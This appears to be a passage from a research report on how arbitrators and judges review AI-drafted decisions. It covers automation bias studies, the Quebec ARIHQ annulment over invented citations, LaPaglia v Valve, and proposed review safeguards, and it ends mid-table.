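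The staff did less well when the score was too high. They overrode 43% of the calls wrongly labelled mandatory, against 34% of all mandatory calls, so they still investigated most of the mislabelled ones. Below the top of the scale, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff corrected for scores that were too high. The need for a supervisor's approval may explain some of this, and so may the stakes, because an unnecessary visit seems a smaller mistake than missing a neglected child.

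De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise a study of judges in Maryland, where people had made errors in calculating recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. In both places, whether an error got through depended partly on its direction. An arbitrator might similarly be more alert to a draft that awards too much than to one that awards too little, or the reverse, which would disadvantage one of the parties.

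The staff made up for the fault call by call, but nothing in the study suggests that any of them realised there was a fault. They had the call and the family's history in front of them and reached a sensible decision in spite of the score. That is enough to protect the family in question, but it does not get the software repaired. Similarly, an arbitrator who changes thirty days of delay to twelve without telling anyone about the error corrects one award, but the tool may go on missing extensions in other cases.

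### What the hotline staff could see

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer some explanations for why the staff did so well, but say the records cannot test them. The staff heard the call, which the tool did not use. They could also open the county's records, so when the tool wrongly counted a parent's earlier cases as zero, they could still look up the correct history. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Finally, the tool gave them only a number. If it had also displayed a summary of the family's history, they might have noticed the zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped looking at the original records.

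An arbitrator in a documents-only case has no close equivalent of the call, because there is no witness to hear and the AAA-ICDR's rules confine the arbitrator and the software to the same submissions. The arbitrator may know things about the construction trade that the software doesn't, but not about the particular roof in dispute.

In arbitration, the case file is the counterpart to the county's records. The zeros on the hotline were a failure to retrieve information that existed, and so is a draft that overlooks exhibit 14. The hotline is a fair comparison for missed documents if the arbitrator reads the file, where the exhibit can still be found, and not only the draft's account of it. The comparison is poor for a wrong legal test, because the right test may not be in the file at all.

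The other two explanations are less encouraging. A draft award gives arbitrators a tidy summary, which the hotline staff did not have, and it runs to forty pages rather than a few lines. Today's arbitrators do have prior experience of writing awards without AI, but those who join a roster in ten years may not. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the same worry about staff who started after the tool was introduced.

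They also point out that research on automation bias has mostly used tasks with an answer that somebody could in principle find, such as diagnosing a fault, while research on people who distrust algorithms has mostly used forecasts, such as who will be arrested again. This matters for all the records in this section because bail, sentencing and child welfare decisions depend on forecasts, while much of an arbitrator's work does not. If people defer more when a task has a findable answer, we should expect arbitrators to defer more than the judges in Virginia and the mid-Atlantic city, whose override rates were high.

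### What courts miss without AI

This evidence is of little use unless we know how many errors people make when no machine is involved. The Stanford team that tested a review tool on law students also audited 100 debt cases in which a California court had granted judgment because the defendant never responded. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, is another version of that study and reports the audit. The research assistants who had set the right answers for the experiment also checked these files, spending about fourteen minutes on each.

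They found that 37 of the 100 cases had errors that the company should have had to correct before getting judgment. Four more serious cases had inconsistent amounts, and the court should have awarded less. Another four had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, such as a claim brought too late or missing essential documents. The team estimates that this court alone may issue many hundreds of wrong judgments a year in debt cases.

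A sample of granted judgments cannot give a detection rate, because it leaves out any bad requests that the court refused. The team's random sample of requests can, and in that sample the court had caught none of the six serious defects. This is a poor result, but the sample is small, and a court that caught 39% of such defects would still miss all six about one time in twenty.

One weakness of the audit is that the right answers were not always obvious. The assistants' separate readings agreed only 85% of the time on whether the company had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time. Another panel might therefore judge some of the 37 lesser errors differently.

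The students in the experiment had more time than the court's staff and an explicit checklist, which the staff did not use. Without AI, the students rejected 79% of the cases with defects that should have prevented judgment, but also 19% of the cases without such defects. With the tool, they caught 86% of the defective cases and wrongly rejected 9% of the others. Since the students caught most of the defective cases even without AI, a general human inability to spot missing documents does not explain the court's record.

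The error rate in these files is too high a baseline for an arbitration in which both sides argue, because a debtor's lawyer would have pointed out that the claim was four years too late. Still, the audit makes it harder to treat unaided human decisions as the safe alternative. Nobody has published the rate of serious mistakes in arbitration, either for arbitrators working alone or for AI-drafted awards after review. If those rates were one in twenty and one in thirty, the AI-drafted awards would be an improvement, even if the arbitrators missed most of the software's errors.

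Even fewer records of this kind exist for language models in live courts. The chat logs from JudgeGPT in Pakistan show what judges asked, but not which wrong answers they rejected. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study of their tool at the California court, with staff using it on real cases, before it is deployed permanently. If the court keeps the tool's recommendations alongside its own decisions, and someone checks a sample of both against the case files, they could count the errors that staff caught, missed or introduced.

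## Annulled awards, withdrawn rulings and surveys of use

In a few court cases, a decision-maker undoubtedly signed a serious error, since the decision cites authorities that do not exist. The best-documented one in arbitration is the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), in which Justice Martin Sheehan annulled an award on 22 April. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes it as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

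### The dispute in ARIHQ v Santé Québec

Centre de Santé Osman runs a residence for adults who need care, and a public health body in Montreal, now part of Santé Québec, refers residents to it. The two signed agreements in August 2019, but the first resident did not arrive until July 2022. Osman wanted about CAD 1,225,000 for the period in between.

The agreements incorporated a national agreement negotiated by ARIHQ, the association that represents such residences. The national agreement gave a residence 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. The health body confirmed its refusal to pay on 3 November 2021, and ARIHQ sent the notice on 1 August 2024, almost three years later. The health body asked the arbitrator to dismiss the case as late. ARIHQ and Osman replied that the law gave them three years to sue, and that Quebec's Civil Code forbids parties from agreeing on a different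 limitation period.

The parties had chosen the arbitrator from a list of ten. He heard half a day of argument on 7 July 2025 and dismissed the claim on 8 August. He ruled that the 90-day deadline was a valid forfeiture clause, one that ends a right if its holder does not act in time.

### Five footnotes

The arbitrator supported this ruling with five footnotes.

| Authority cited | What the arbitrator used it for | What the court found |
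|---|---|---|
| A 2016 article by the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand | Courts must not confuse limitation periods with forfeiture | Nobody can find the article |
| *City of Montreal v. Syndicat des cols bleus*, Court of Appeal, 2005 | Forfeiture clauses are valid if clear and reasonable | No such decision, and the reference number belongs to another case |
| *Groleau v. Yellow Pages*, Superior Court, 2011 | Contractual forfeiture is lawful | No such decision, and the number belongs to another case |
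| *Tremblay v. Commission scolaire de la Jonquière*, Court of Appeal, 2002 | A forfeiture clause is not a limitation period | No such decision, and the number belongs to another case |
| *CHU Ste-Justine* arbitration, 2018 | An arbitration panel had accepted a contractual 30-day limit | No such award. A real decision with a similar number applied a 30-day limit from the Labour Code, not from a contract |

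The law firm Gowling WLG counts six bad authorities because it treats the real Labour Code decision as a separate citation. On either count, the arbitrator had no genuine support for his legal analysis. His other case references appeared only where he summarised the parties' positions.

The losing side discovered the problem when it could not find the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Delegating To AI*. Osman then filed the unrelated decisions that the reference numbers lead to, and SOQUIJ, a Quebec legal publisher, confirmed that the 2018 award did not exist.

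According to Mondaq, neither party had raised these authorities during the arbitration, which should have made the arbitrator suspicious of them. He also had a month between the hearing and the award, and looking up five references takes less than an hour, so lack of time is not a convincing explanation for his failure to check them.

The error still nearly went uncorrected. Quebec law allows three months to seek annulment, and ARIHQ and Osman applied on 5 and 6 November 2025, only days before the deadline.

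### Why the court annulled the award

ARIHQ and Osman first argued that the 90-day deadline was contrary to public policy. The Quebec Superior Court rejected this argument because a court cannot review the merits of an award, even when the arbitrator has misinterpreted a mandatory law.

The court nevertheless explained the law, and its explanation suggests that the arbitrator was wrong to treat the contractual deadline as a forfeiture period, because only legislation can create one in Quebec. But the result was defensible, because the Court of Appeal had enforced a 120-day notice requirement in a construction contract in 2012. The court would not have annulled an award that made the same mistake but cited no invented authorities.

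The second argument succeeded. Quebec courts can annul an award if the arbitrator did not follow the applicable procedure, and the court held that this procedure requires the arbitrator to decide the case personally. Parties choose arbitrators for their expertise and experience. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only their own opinion.

The court also relied on the value of writing reasons, quoting the Court of Appeal's observation that a decision-maker often discovers that a first impression was wrong only when trying to justify it. This is a strong objection to AI drafts in general, even accurate ones, because an arbitrator who edits finished reasons may never notice flaws in the argument that writing them would have exposed.

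Arbitrators may still use research assistants, clerks, translators and help with citations, and may consult colleagues, as long as they remain responsible for the drafting. The court noted that lawyers use language models to summarise documents, transcribe recordings, polish text and do legal research, and it saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable tool if the user verifies the results. It added that the pitfalls are greater for decision-makers, so the list is not permission for arbitrators to do everything on it.

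The court does not automatically annul an award for a breach of procedure. It first asks whether the breach was significant, then weighs its nature, whether it undermined the integrity of the proceedings, and how far it affected the award. The court said the result could differ if an arbitrator used AI minimally or on a less important issue.

Here the false authorities were central to the reasoning. A party could reasonably believe that checking them would have made the arbitrator reconsider, and the court concluded that the breach had probably had a significant impact on the outcome. That conclusion is the least convincing step in the judgment, because a careful check might have led the arbitrator to the 2012 decision and the same result. However, another arbitrator had reached a different conclusion on the same issue.

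Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* compares the judgment with practice under the New York Convention, where some courts also require the party resisting an award to show that the irregularity changed the outcome. ARIHQ and Osman might have failed that test.

The court ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. No appeal appears to have been reported by October 2026.

### Whether the arbitrator delegated anything

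The court inferred from the citations that, on the balance of probabilities, the arbitrator had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome". It did so without expert evidence, and nobody proved which AI tool he used or what he asked it to do.

A reader's comment under Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026), a news report on the judgment, gives a different account. The comment is signed with the arbitrator's name, but it is not certain that he wrote it. The commenter claims to have written the whole award alone and afterwards added references that an unidentified source of support had offered. He admits that he trusted this source and had no formal procedure for checking its suggestions, but denies that he delegated the decision.

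If the comment is accurate, the court was right that nobody had checked the references but wrong about who did the reasoning. A person could plausibly have written the analysis first and then asked software for cases that support it. The comment's claim that the references were merely accessory is harder to accept, because the arbitrator had written that the Court of Appeal "confirms" the validity of forfeiture clauses, which implies that binding precedent settles the point.

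Lawyers also read the judgment differently on this question. *No Delegation of Judgment* (Dubreuille, 2026) limits annulment to cases in which AI supplied the reasoning and the tribunal did not effectively verify it. *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* (Ziegler and Cyr, 2026) treats improper delegation and failure to verify as alternative grounds for annulment. If an arbitrator reasoned independently and then added five invented cases, the award would stand on Dubreuille's reading but could be annulled on Ziegler and Cyr's. Dubreuille's reading is closer to what the court decided, because the court annulled the award for delegation and used the failure to check as evidence of it.

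### The rule against delegating the decision

The principle behind the judgment is widely accepted. Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* finds it in guidance from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, the AAA-ICDR, the SCC Arbitration Institute, and arbitration centres in Vienna and Silicon Valley. None of this guidance is law, but the New York Convention lets a court refuse to enforce an award if the procedure departed from the parties' agreement.

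The bodies differ on how much help counts as delegation. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* quotes the Chartered Institute's guideline, which advises tribunals not to delegate legal analysis, research and interpretation of facts and law, or the application of law to facts, if this could influence a decision. Nearly the same tasks make a tool high-risk under point 8(a) of the AI Act. The Act permits such tools with human oversight, so an arbitrator could comply with the Act and still depart from the guideline.

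Parties can also agree to give AI a larger role. Arbitration Matters argues that the judgment leaves very little room for annulment if the parties requested AI decision-making, and cites the AAA-ICDR's platform as an example of such a model. That seems right if the losing party complains only that the software proposed the outcome. But parties who use that platform also agree that a human arbitrator will review and validate the draft. If the arbitrator signed it unread, the losing party could argue that the agreed procedure was not followed.

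The rule protects the parties' choice of decision-maker, not the accuracy of the decision. An arbitrator breaks it by signing a draft without reading it, even if the draft is correct, but not by studying the roofing file for two weeks and still wrongly counting thirty days of delay.

### LaPaglia v Valve

A California case shows how hard it is to prove that an arbitrator delegated work to AI when the award contains no invented citations. John LaPaglia, a consumer, lost an antitrust arbitration against Valve, the company that runs the Steam games store. In his *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, he asked a federal court to annul the award on three grounds, including that the arbitrator had combined LaPaglia's claims with those of 22 other people.

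He also alleged that the arbitrator had relied on AI to decide the case. In the motion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), LaPaglia pointed to statements in the award that had no citation and, he said, no basis in the record. One was that the games platform Roblox had succeeded with horror elements, which LaPaglia said it does not have. Others concerned a partnership between Sony and Microsoft, and competition for the Chinese market. A law clerk had asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI wrote the Roblox paragraph, and ChatGPT answered that the writing suggested AI.

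According to Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI*, LaPaglia's petition claimed that the arbitrator had said he used AI to write articles and wanted to decide the case quickly because he had a trip to the Galápagos Islands planned.

LaPaglia's legal ground was that the arbitrator had exceeded his authority. The contract provided for "a neutral arbitrator" and a written decision with reasons, and LaPaglia took this to mean that a human had to make the decision and give the reasons. He compared the use of AI to cases in which courts had annulled awards because someone other than the appointed arbitrator took part in the decision.

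Valve replied that the only evidence of AI use was ChatGPT's opinion of one paragraph in a 27-page award. It added that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration for filing citations fabricated by AI. It also said that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that does not contain it. The Volokh Conspiracy traced the quotation to an annotation printed with the case.

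ChatGPT's answer deserves almost no weight, because chatbots cannot reliably identify who wrote a paragraph. If the statements did come from outside the record, they are better evidence that something went wrong, but they don't show that AI was responsible, since an arbitrator who follows the games industry could have added them from memory.

In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition on 9 December for lack of jurisdiction, without considering any of this. The case raised no federal question, as Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* explains, and the amount in dispute did not meet the $75,000 threshold for the other route into federal court. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) argues that LaPaglia would have had a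 difficult case even if the court had jurisdiction, because he would have had to prove that AI led the arbitrator to exceed his powers or disregard the law.

### Rulings that courts withdrew or reversed

Judges have made the same kind of mistake. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce case because it relied on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and the judge had signed it. The judge was in much the same position as an arbitrator with an AI draft, but had more reason to be suspicious because the draft came from one of the parties.

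Two US federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a securities case against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers pointed out that his opinion contained quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions and misstated the outcomes of some cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The state's lawyers noticed that his order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

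Senator Chuck Grassley published both judges' explanations that October. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both judges said their drafts went onto the public docket before staff had finished the usual review.

If these explanations are accurate, nobody checked the citations. The two rulings are therefore little guide to how many errors a judge would catch by reading a draft against its sources. They do show that a signed decision is poor evidence that anyone made that check, even when the signer has the competence, training, authority and staff that Article 26 of the AI Act would require. A sole arbitrator often has no clerk to make the check, and no later stage at which a colleague might notice that it was missed.

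### What surveys can add

These cases might be rare accidents or a small part of a common practice. The *2025 International Arbitration Survey*, by Queen Mary University of London and the law firm White & Case, is the largest recent survey of the field, with 2,402 questionnaires and 117 interviews. About 90% of respondents expected to use AI for research, data analysis and document review, and about half named errors and bias as an obstacle to using it more.

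The respondents included arbitrators, lawyers for the parties, in-house counsel and others, so the 90% is not an estimate of how many arbitrators will use AI. The questionnaire also circulated openly, so it had no meaningful response rate, and people interested in arbitration technology may have been more likely to answer.

Northwestern University's 2026 survey covered people who decide cases, but only 112 of them, all federal judges. Even if the sample was random, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Judges who use AI in ways they would rather not discuss may also have been less willing to take part.

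The main problem with surveys is that they record what people believe or admit about their own checking, and a larger sample would not solve it. The professionals in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment were poor judges of their own reliance on AI. An arbitrator may sincerely report verifying every draft after checking only that the case names looked familiar. No published survey appears to have compared arbitrators' answers with the files they reviewed.

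### Errors that leave no trace

Someone on the other side discovered each of the confirmed failures by looking up a reference or comparing the decision with the record. An invented case is unusually easy to expose because the losing party has a reason to look for it, the search takes minutes, and the result is hard to dispute. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without such an obvious sign.

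Usually they could not. Suppose the arbitrator in the roofing case follows the draft in giving the contractor's site diary more weight than the subcontractor's emails. The subcontractor will think the arbitrator weighed the evidence badly, as losing parties often do, but cannot tell whether the arbitrator considered the emails at all. If the award never mentions waiver, the subcontractor will notice, but cannot know whether the software left the argument out or the arbitrator thought it too weak to discuss. A good lawyer may spot a wrong legal test, but such an error is not a reason to annul the award, as the Quebec court confirmed.

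The published cases are therefore a badly skewed sample. Suppose that out of 1,000 AI-drafted awards, ten cite an invented case and fifty are wrong because the arbitrator accepted a slanted account of the evidence. If the losing parties expose eight of the invented cases and none of the slanted accounts, the public will learn of eight failures, all of them about citations. The public would still learn of only those eight if there were 500 awards based on slanted accounts.

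Nobody can calculate a failure rate, even for invented citations, because most awards are confidential and nobody publishes how many were written with AI help. Challenging an award also costs money. Osman could justify the expense with CAD 1,225,000 at stake, but a subcontractor with a $96,000 claim might not be able to. The number of annulments could rise because arbitrators check less carefully, because more of them use AI, or because losing parties start checking footnotes after reading about the Quebec case.

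The number could also fall because arbitrators who sign AI drafts unread become much harder to catch. A drafting tool that checks its citations against a legal database will produce fewer invented cases, which is an improvement, but it would also remove the kind of evidence that exposed the arbitrator in Quebec.

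## Which measures make human review work better

Courts rarely discover that an arbitrator reviewed an AI draft carelessly, so any remedy has to work before the arbitrator signs. Researchers and regulators have proposed many, from hiding the draft from the reviewer at first to planting mistakes in it. A remedy is worth having if reviewers correct more wrong drafts without spoiling too many good ones. No trial of these remedies appears to have involved arbitrators, so the evidence comes mostly from the public and from doctors.

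### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An arbitrator who forms a view before opening the draft can compare the two, and the draft cannot anchor that first view. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 150 people in Spain in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants read witness statements about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw an assessment from a fictitious AI system, which fitted the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. About half gave their own rating before seeing the AI's assessment, and the rest gave theirs afterwards.

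In the third case, where the AI's assessment was wrong, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. Most of this advantage disappeared when both groups then had to confirm or change the AI's assessment. At that step, 43.2% of those who had judged first gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

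Of the 74 participants who judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 chose "medium", a compromise between the AI and the witnesses. Since 49 were right at first and only 32 at the end, at least 17 gave up a correct judgment. An arbitrator would make a similar compromise by counting twelve days of delay, reading an AI draft that counts thirty, and settling on twenty.

A second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and clearer testimony, gave a similar result. People's judgments were closer to the testimony when they made them before seeing the AI's wrong assessment. After seeing it, 31.3% of those who had judged first got all three cases with a wrong AI assessment right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

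Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Green and Chen with a better outcome. People predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again, and they were most accurate when they predicted first, saw an algorithm's estimate and then predicted again. The outcome was probably better because algorithms tend to predict such things more accurately than people do, so moving towards the algorithm's estimate usually helped. People who decide first can still be swayed by an AI, and the effect on their accuracy depends on whether the AI is right.

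The measure still suits a documents-only arbitration, because the arbitrator can read the parties' submissions before reading anything the software wrote. At the AAA-ICDR, that would mean reading them before the AI's summaries, its analysis of the issues and the draft award. The arbitrator also needs a rule for when to change that first view. One option is to record it in a dated note and depart from it only on finding a specific document, argument or authority that the note overlooked or misread. If the AI's draft disagreed with a note that relied on exhibit 14, the arbitrator would reread exhibit 14 instead of compromising between the two. This rule is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it.

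### Prompts that make reviewers stop and think

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for steps that interrupt a quick judgment and make a person think the problem through. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such steps in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested answers, some of them wrong.

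Some participants had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their choice. Others saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and others only after waiting 30 seconds. For comparison, two groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also saw a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Another comparison group had no AI.

The forcing steps significantly reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with the immediate explanations, but people still followed some bad advice when they would have done better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others, which is mildly encouraging for arbitrators, whose work involves a lot of it. However, arbitrators may have less over-reliance to correct than online workers, since the *Survey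 for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found weaker automation bias among experts doing their own kind of work.

A 30-second wait would not help an arbitrator who is about to read forty pages. A prompt to rule out an alternative explicitly would be more useful. For example, the arbitrator could write three sentences on why the subcontractor might win the waiver point before approving a draft that decides it against the subcontractor. Buçinca and colleagues list this kind of prompt among the forcing steps used elsewhere, but did not test it. The low ratings should concern institutions, because an arbitrator who dislikes a prompt will soon start answering it with stock phrases.

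### Explanations, confidence scores and links to the record

An explanation of the AI's reasons lets a reviewer look for flaws in them, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation.

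Other experiments have found benefits from explanations. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the research as showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. The maze experiments showed the same pattern. The reasons in a draft award are quick to read but slow to check, so they may increase over-reliance. An institution cannot remove them, because an award needs reasons, but it can withhold them until the arbitrator has recorded a view.

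The case for confidence scores is weaker. The EDPS recommends them, but they made no significant difference in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. It is also unclear what a score would measure in a draft award. A figure of 90% beside the finding on delay could refer to how reliably the software read exhibit 14, or to how likely it is to have found every relevant exhibit. A system that has overlooked exhibit 14 may still give a high score to its finding of thirty days. The provider could make the score useful by showing that findings marked 90% are correct nine times in ten, but only for findings that can be checked.

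Links from each statement to the record are the most promising interface measure because they make checking easier. The law students in the Los Angeles debt experiment were more accurate with a tool that had such links, but the experiment did not include a tool without them, so it is unclear how much the links contributed to the gain.

Links do little to help reviewers catch omissions. A provider could also have the software list the exhibits it searched before it states that no written approval exists. The arbitrator would then see if the list left out the site emails. This suggestion is plausible but not based on evidence.

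### Warnings and training

A notice that AI can make mistakes is the easiest way to make an arbitrator aware of automation bias, but it is unlikely to do much, because the arbitrator already knows this and the notice doesn't identify what to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. A drafting tool could, for example, come with the statement "in tests, this tool overlooked a later change to the schedule in 8 of 100 files" (an invented figure). An arbitrator who read that would have a reason to search for exhibit 14.

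*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied on a writing assistant less when researchers described values the AI might have. Less reliance does not necessarily mean better correction, since a wary arbitrator may also rewrite sound paragraphs. The study is still relevant because reviewing an award involves both choosing between right and wrong answers and writing with AI, and the paper notes that most remedies for over-reliance have targeted the first.

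Training has a mixed record. The course that the doctors in Pakistan took did not fully protect them from flawed recommendations. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which forcing steps at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than general education about bias did. The EDPS reports that exposing people to actual failures during training can reduce automation bias.

Training of this kind would suit arbitrators. An institution could give a new reviewer a closed case with a draft that omits exhibit 14, let them approve it, and then show them what they missed. The session would take a few hours and not delay any live dispute. The institution would need to repeat the session when the software changes, because a new version may make different errors.

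### Planted test errors

Airport security staff search thousands of bags without finding a weapon, so their equipment sometimes inserts an image of one. According to the EDPS, the fake items in this method, called Threat Image Projection, appear at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught each one. The method is meant to keep attention high and give screeners practice that real threats are too rare to provide.

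The EDPS recommends similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions but gives no figures on how well they work. The visual-search experiments only partly support the idea, because the burst of frequent targets that reduced misses also increased false alarms. An arbitrator who expects a planted error in every draft might start changing correct findings.

Planting errors in live drafts to test arbitrators is also risky. If an institution inserted an invented precedent and the arbitrator missed it, the institution would have to reveal it before signature. If that step failed, the binding award would contain a deliberate error. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends a "forced error" mode in its guide to Article 14, but only in test environments, because live use could cause real mistakes. The deployer would run it before launch and as training, then analyse how people responded.

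Planted errors in arbitration therefore belong in closed cases. Tests on closed cases would do less to maintain attention during real work, and arbitrators would probably be more alert than usual, but the tests would be very useful for measuring how often arbitrators catch errors. A short test can't measure one person's detection rate precisely, because an arbitrator who catches seven of ten planted errors could have a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Testing fifty arbitrators on ten errors each would give an average accurate to within roughly four or five percentage points. The test would also have to include sound drafts, to count how often arbitrators wrongly override them.

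### A second independent reviewer

A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed if they do not both miss the same things. In what the EDPS calls sequential review, one person decides and another confirms or challenges the decision. In parallel review, both assess the case without knowing each other's view, so neither influences the other. The EDPS expects both methods to help but reports no trial that measures their benefits.

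A three-member tribunal is the nearest equivalent, but it provides a parallel review only if each member writes down provisional answers before anyone opens the draft. This would add little work, because all three should be reading the file anyway.

A sole arbitrator in a small case has no colleagues, and paying for a second arbitrator could cost more than the AI saves. The institution could instead employ a lawyer to check only the authorities, exhibit references and sums. The lawyer should check these against the file before seeing the arbitrator's corrections. This would have caught the five false footnotes in Quebec, but not a bias towards the contractor's site diary.

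Using a second AI system would be cheaper, but its independence is doubtful if it reads the first system's draft. *Trusting the Tool* studies whether language models that look for security flaws in software rely too heavily on another program's assurances, as people do. Agudo and colleagues propose that the human decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and another person or a committee resolve any disagreement. In their own results, however, people moved away from correct judgments when the AI's opinion came second. A checker that only asks questions, such as "where does the award address the waiver argument?", should cause fewer of these changes than one that proposes a winner.

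### What arbitrators and providers are told to do

As of 2024, only two arbitration bodies had issued guidance on AI, according to Out-Law's *CIArb releases new guidelines for AI use in international arbitration*. The best-known guidance is now the *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration (2025)* from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb). It advises arbitrators to verify AI-generated information independently, do their own research and keep their judgment "free from confirmation bias and other distortions".

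This advice sets a good goal but doesn't explain how to reach it. An arbitrator could comply by studying the file before opening the AI's output, or by opening the output first and then looking for support for it. The second approach encourages the confirmation bias that Ciarb warns about. The guideline also mentions the risk that an arbitrator will defer to an AI tool out of inertia, and responds that arbitrators must take responsibility for their decisions. But in the experiment with professional pilots, making people accountable had no significant effect on their errors.

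Ciarb is more specific about permission. It advises arbitrators to consult the parties before using an AI tool, to refrain from using it if the parties disagree about it, and to consult the other members of the tribunal. Under its longer template for a procedural order, which covers AI that might influence the award, the parties have fourteen days to comment and may ask for a hearing. The tribunal then has another fourteen days to decide. The process could take four weeks or more without settling how the arbitrator will check the tool's output.

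Other institutions have the same gap. The AAA-ICDR has published no method for reviewing a draft, and the shared rule against delegating the decision does not explain how the person deciding should look for errors.

Regulators have gone into more detail, though they wrote for other fields. AESIA's guide, which is not legally binding, uses an insulin pump and a system for granting welfare payments as its examples. Besides forced errors, it recommends testing people after training and recording both the AI's proposal and the human's final decision. An arbitral institution that kept both records could later have experts audit them.

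The Dutch data protection authority published guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. Assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. In a documents-only case the arbitrator may not go beyond the submissions, so the nearest equivalent is to read the submissions instead of the AI's summary.

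The most concrete list is the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. It includes a limit on each reviewer's workload, periodic tests of how people decide without the system, independent review by more than one person for decisions with legal effects, and a record of how often reviewers disagree. It also includes measuring the error detection rate as well as the frequency of overrides.

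Technical standards should eventually turn Article 14 into requirements that providers can test. The draft standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. AESIA listed it as in development in December 2025, and it was still unpublished in October 2026, so providers have no finished European standard for testing whether reviewers catch errors.

The table compares the main instructions with the evidence for them.

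| Instruction | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the AI's output independently | Ciarb | Plausible, but too general to test without specifying a method |
| Take responsibility for the award | Ciarb | Accountability had no significant effect on pilots |
| Decide before seeing the AI's answer | EDPS, as an option | Tested: better first judgments, but little or no lasting gain when the AI was wrong in Agudo and colleagues' experiments |
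| Provide explanations | EDPS | Tested: mixed, and sometimes harmful when the AI is wrong |
| Show confidence scores | EDPS | Tested: no significant effect on average |
| Train people on real failures | EDPS | Some support, none from arbitration |
| Plant errors | EDPS, AESIA | In use at airports; related experiments found more detection but also more false alarms |
| Add an independent reviewer | EDPS | Plausible if the reviewers do not share a starting point |
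| Limit workload and allow enough time | EDPS | Indirect support from research on time pressure and divided attention |

### A review protocol for the roofing dispute

An arbitrator could combine the better-supported measures in the roofing dispute as follows. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

1. Before opening anything the AI wrote, read the submissions and exhibits, and list every argument and disputed fact. The list includes waiver and the eighteen-day extension in exhibit 14.
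2. Research the legal test for each disputed point, starting from the parties' submissions.
3. Write a dated note with a provisional answer on each issue, the exhibits that support it, and a calculation from the contract and invoices.
4. Open the draft and compare it with the list of arguments. If the draft never answers the waiver argument, this is where the omission shows.
5. Look up every authority and open the exhibits behind each disputed finding. For each claim that something is absent, search the file for evidence against it.
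6. Wherever the note and the draft differ, return to the source and write down which is right and why. Do not settle on a figure in between without a reason for that figure.
7. Edit the award, rewrite whatever depended on an error, and report the error to the institution.

The first three steps take the most time because they repeat most of the work of deciding the case without AI. The hours in the next table are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. In the quick-review column, the arbitrator relies on the AI's summary and spot-checks the draft.

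| Task (assumed hours) | Without AI | Quick review | Full protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
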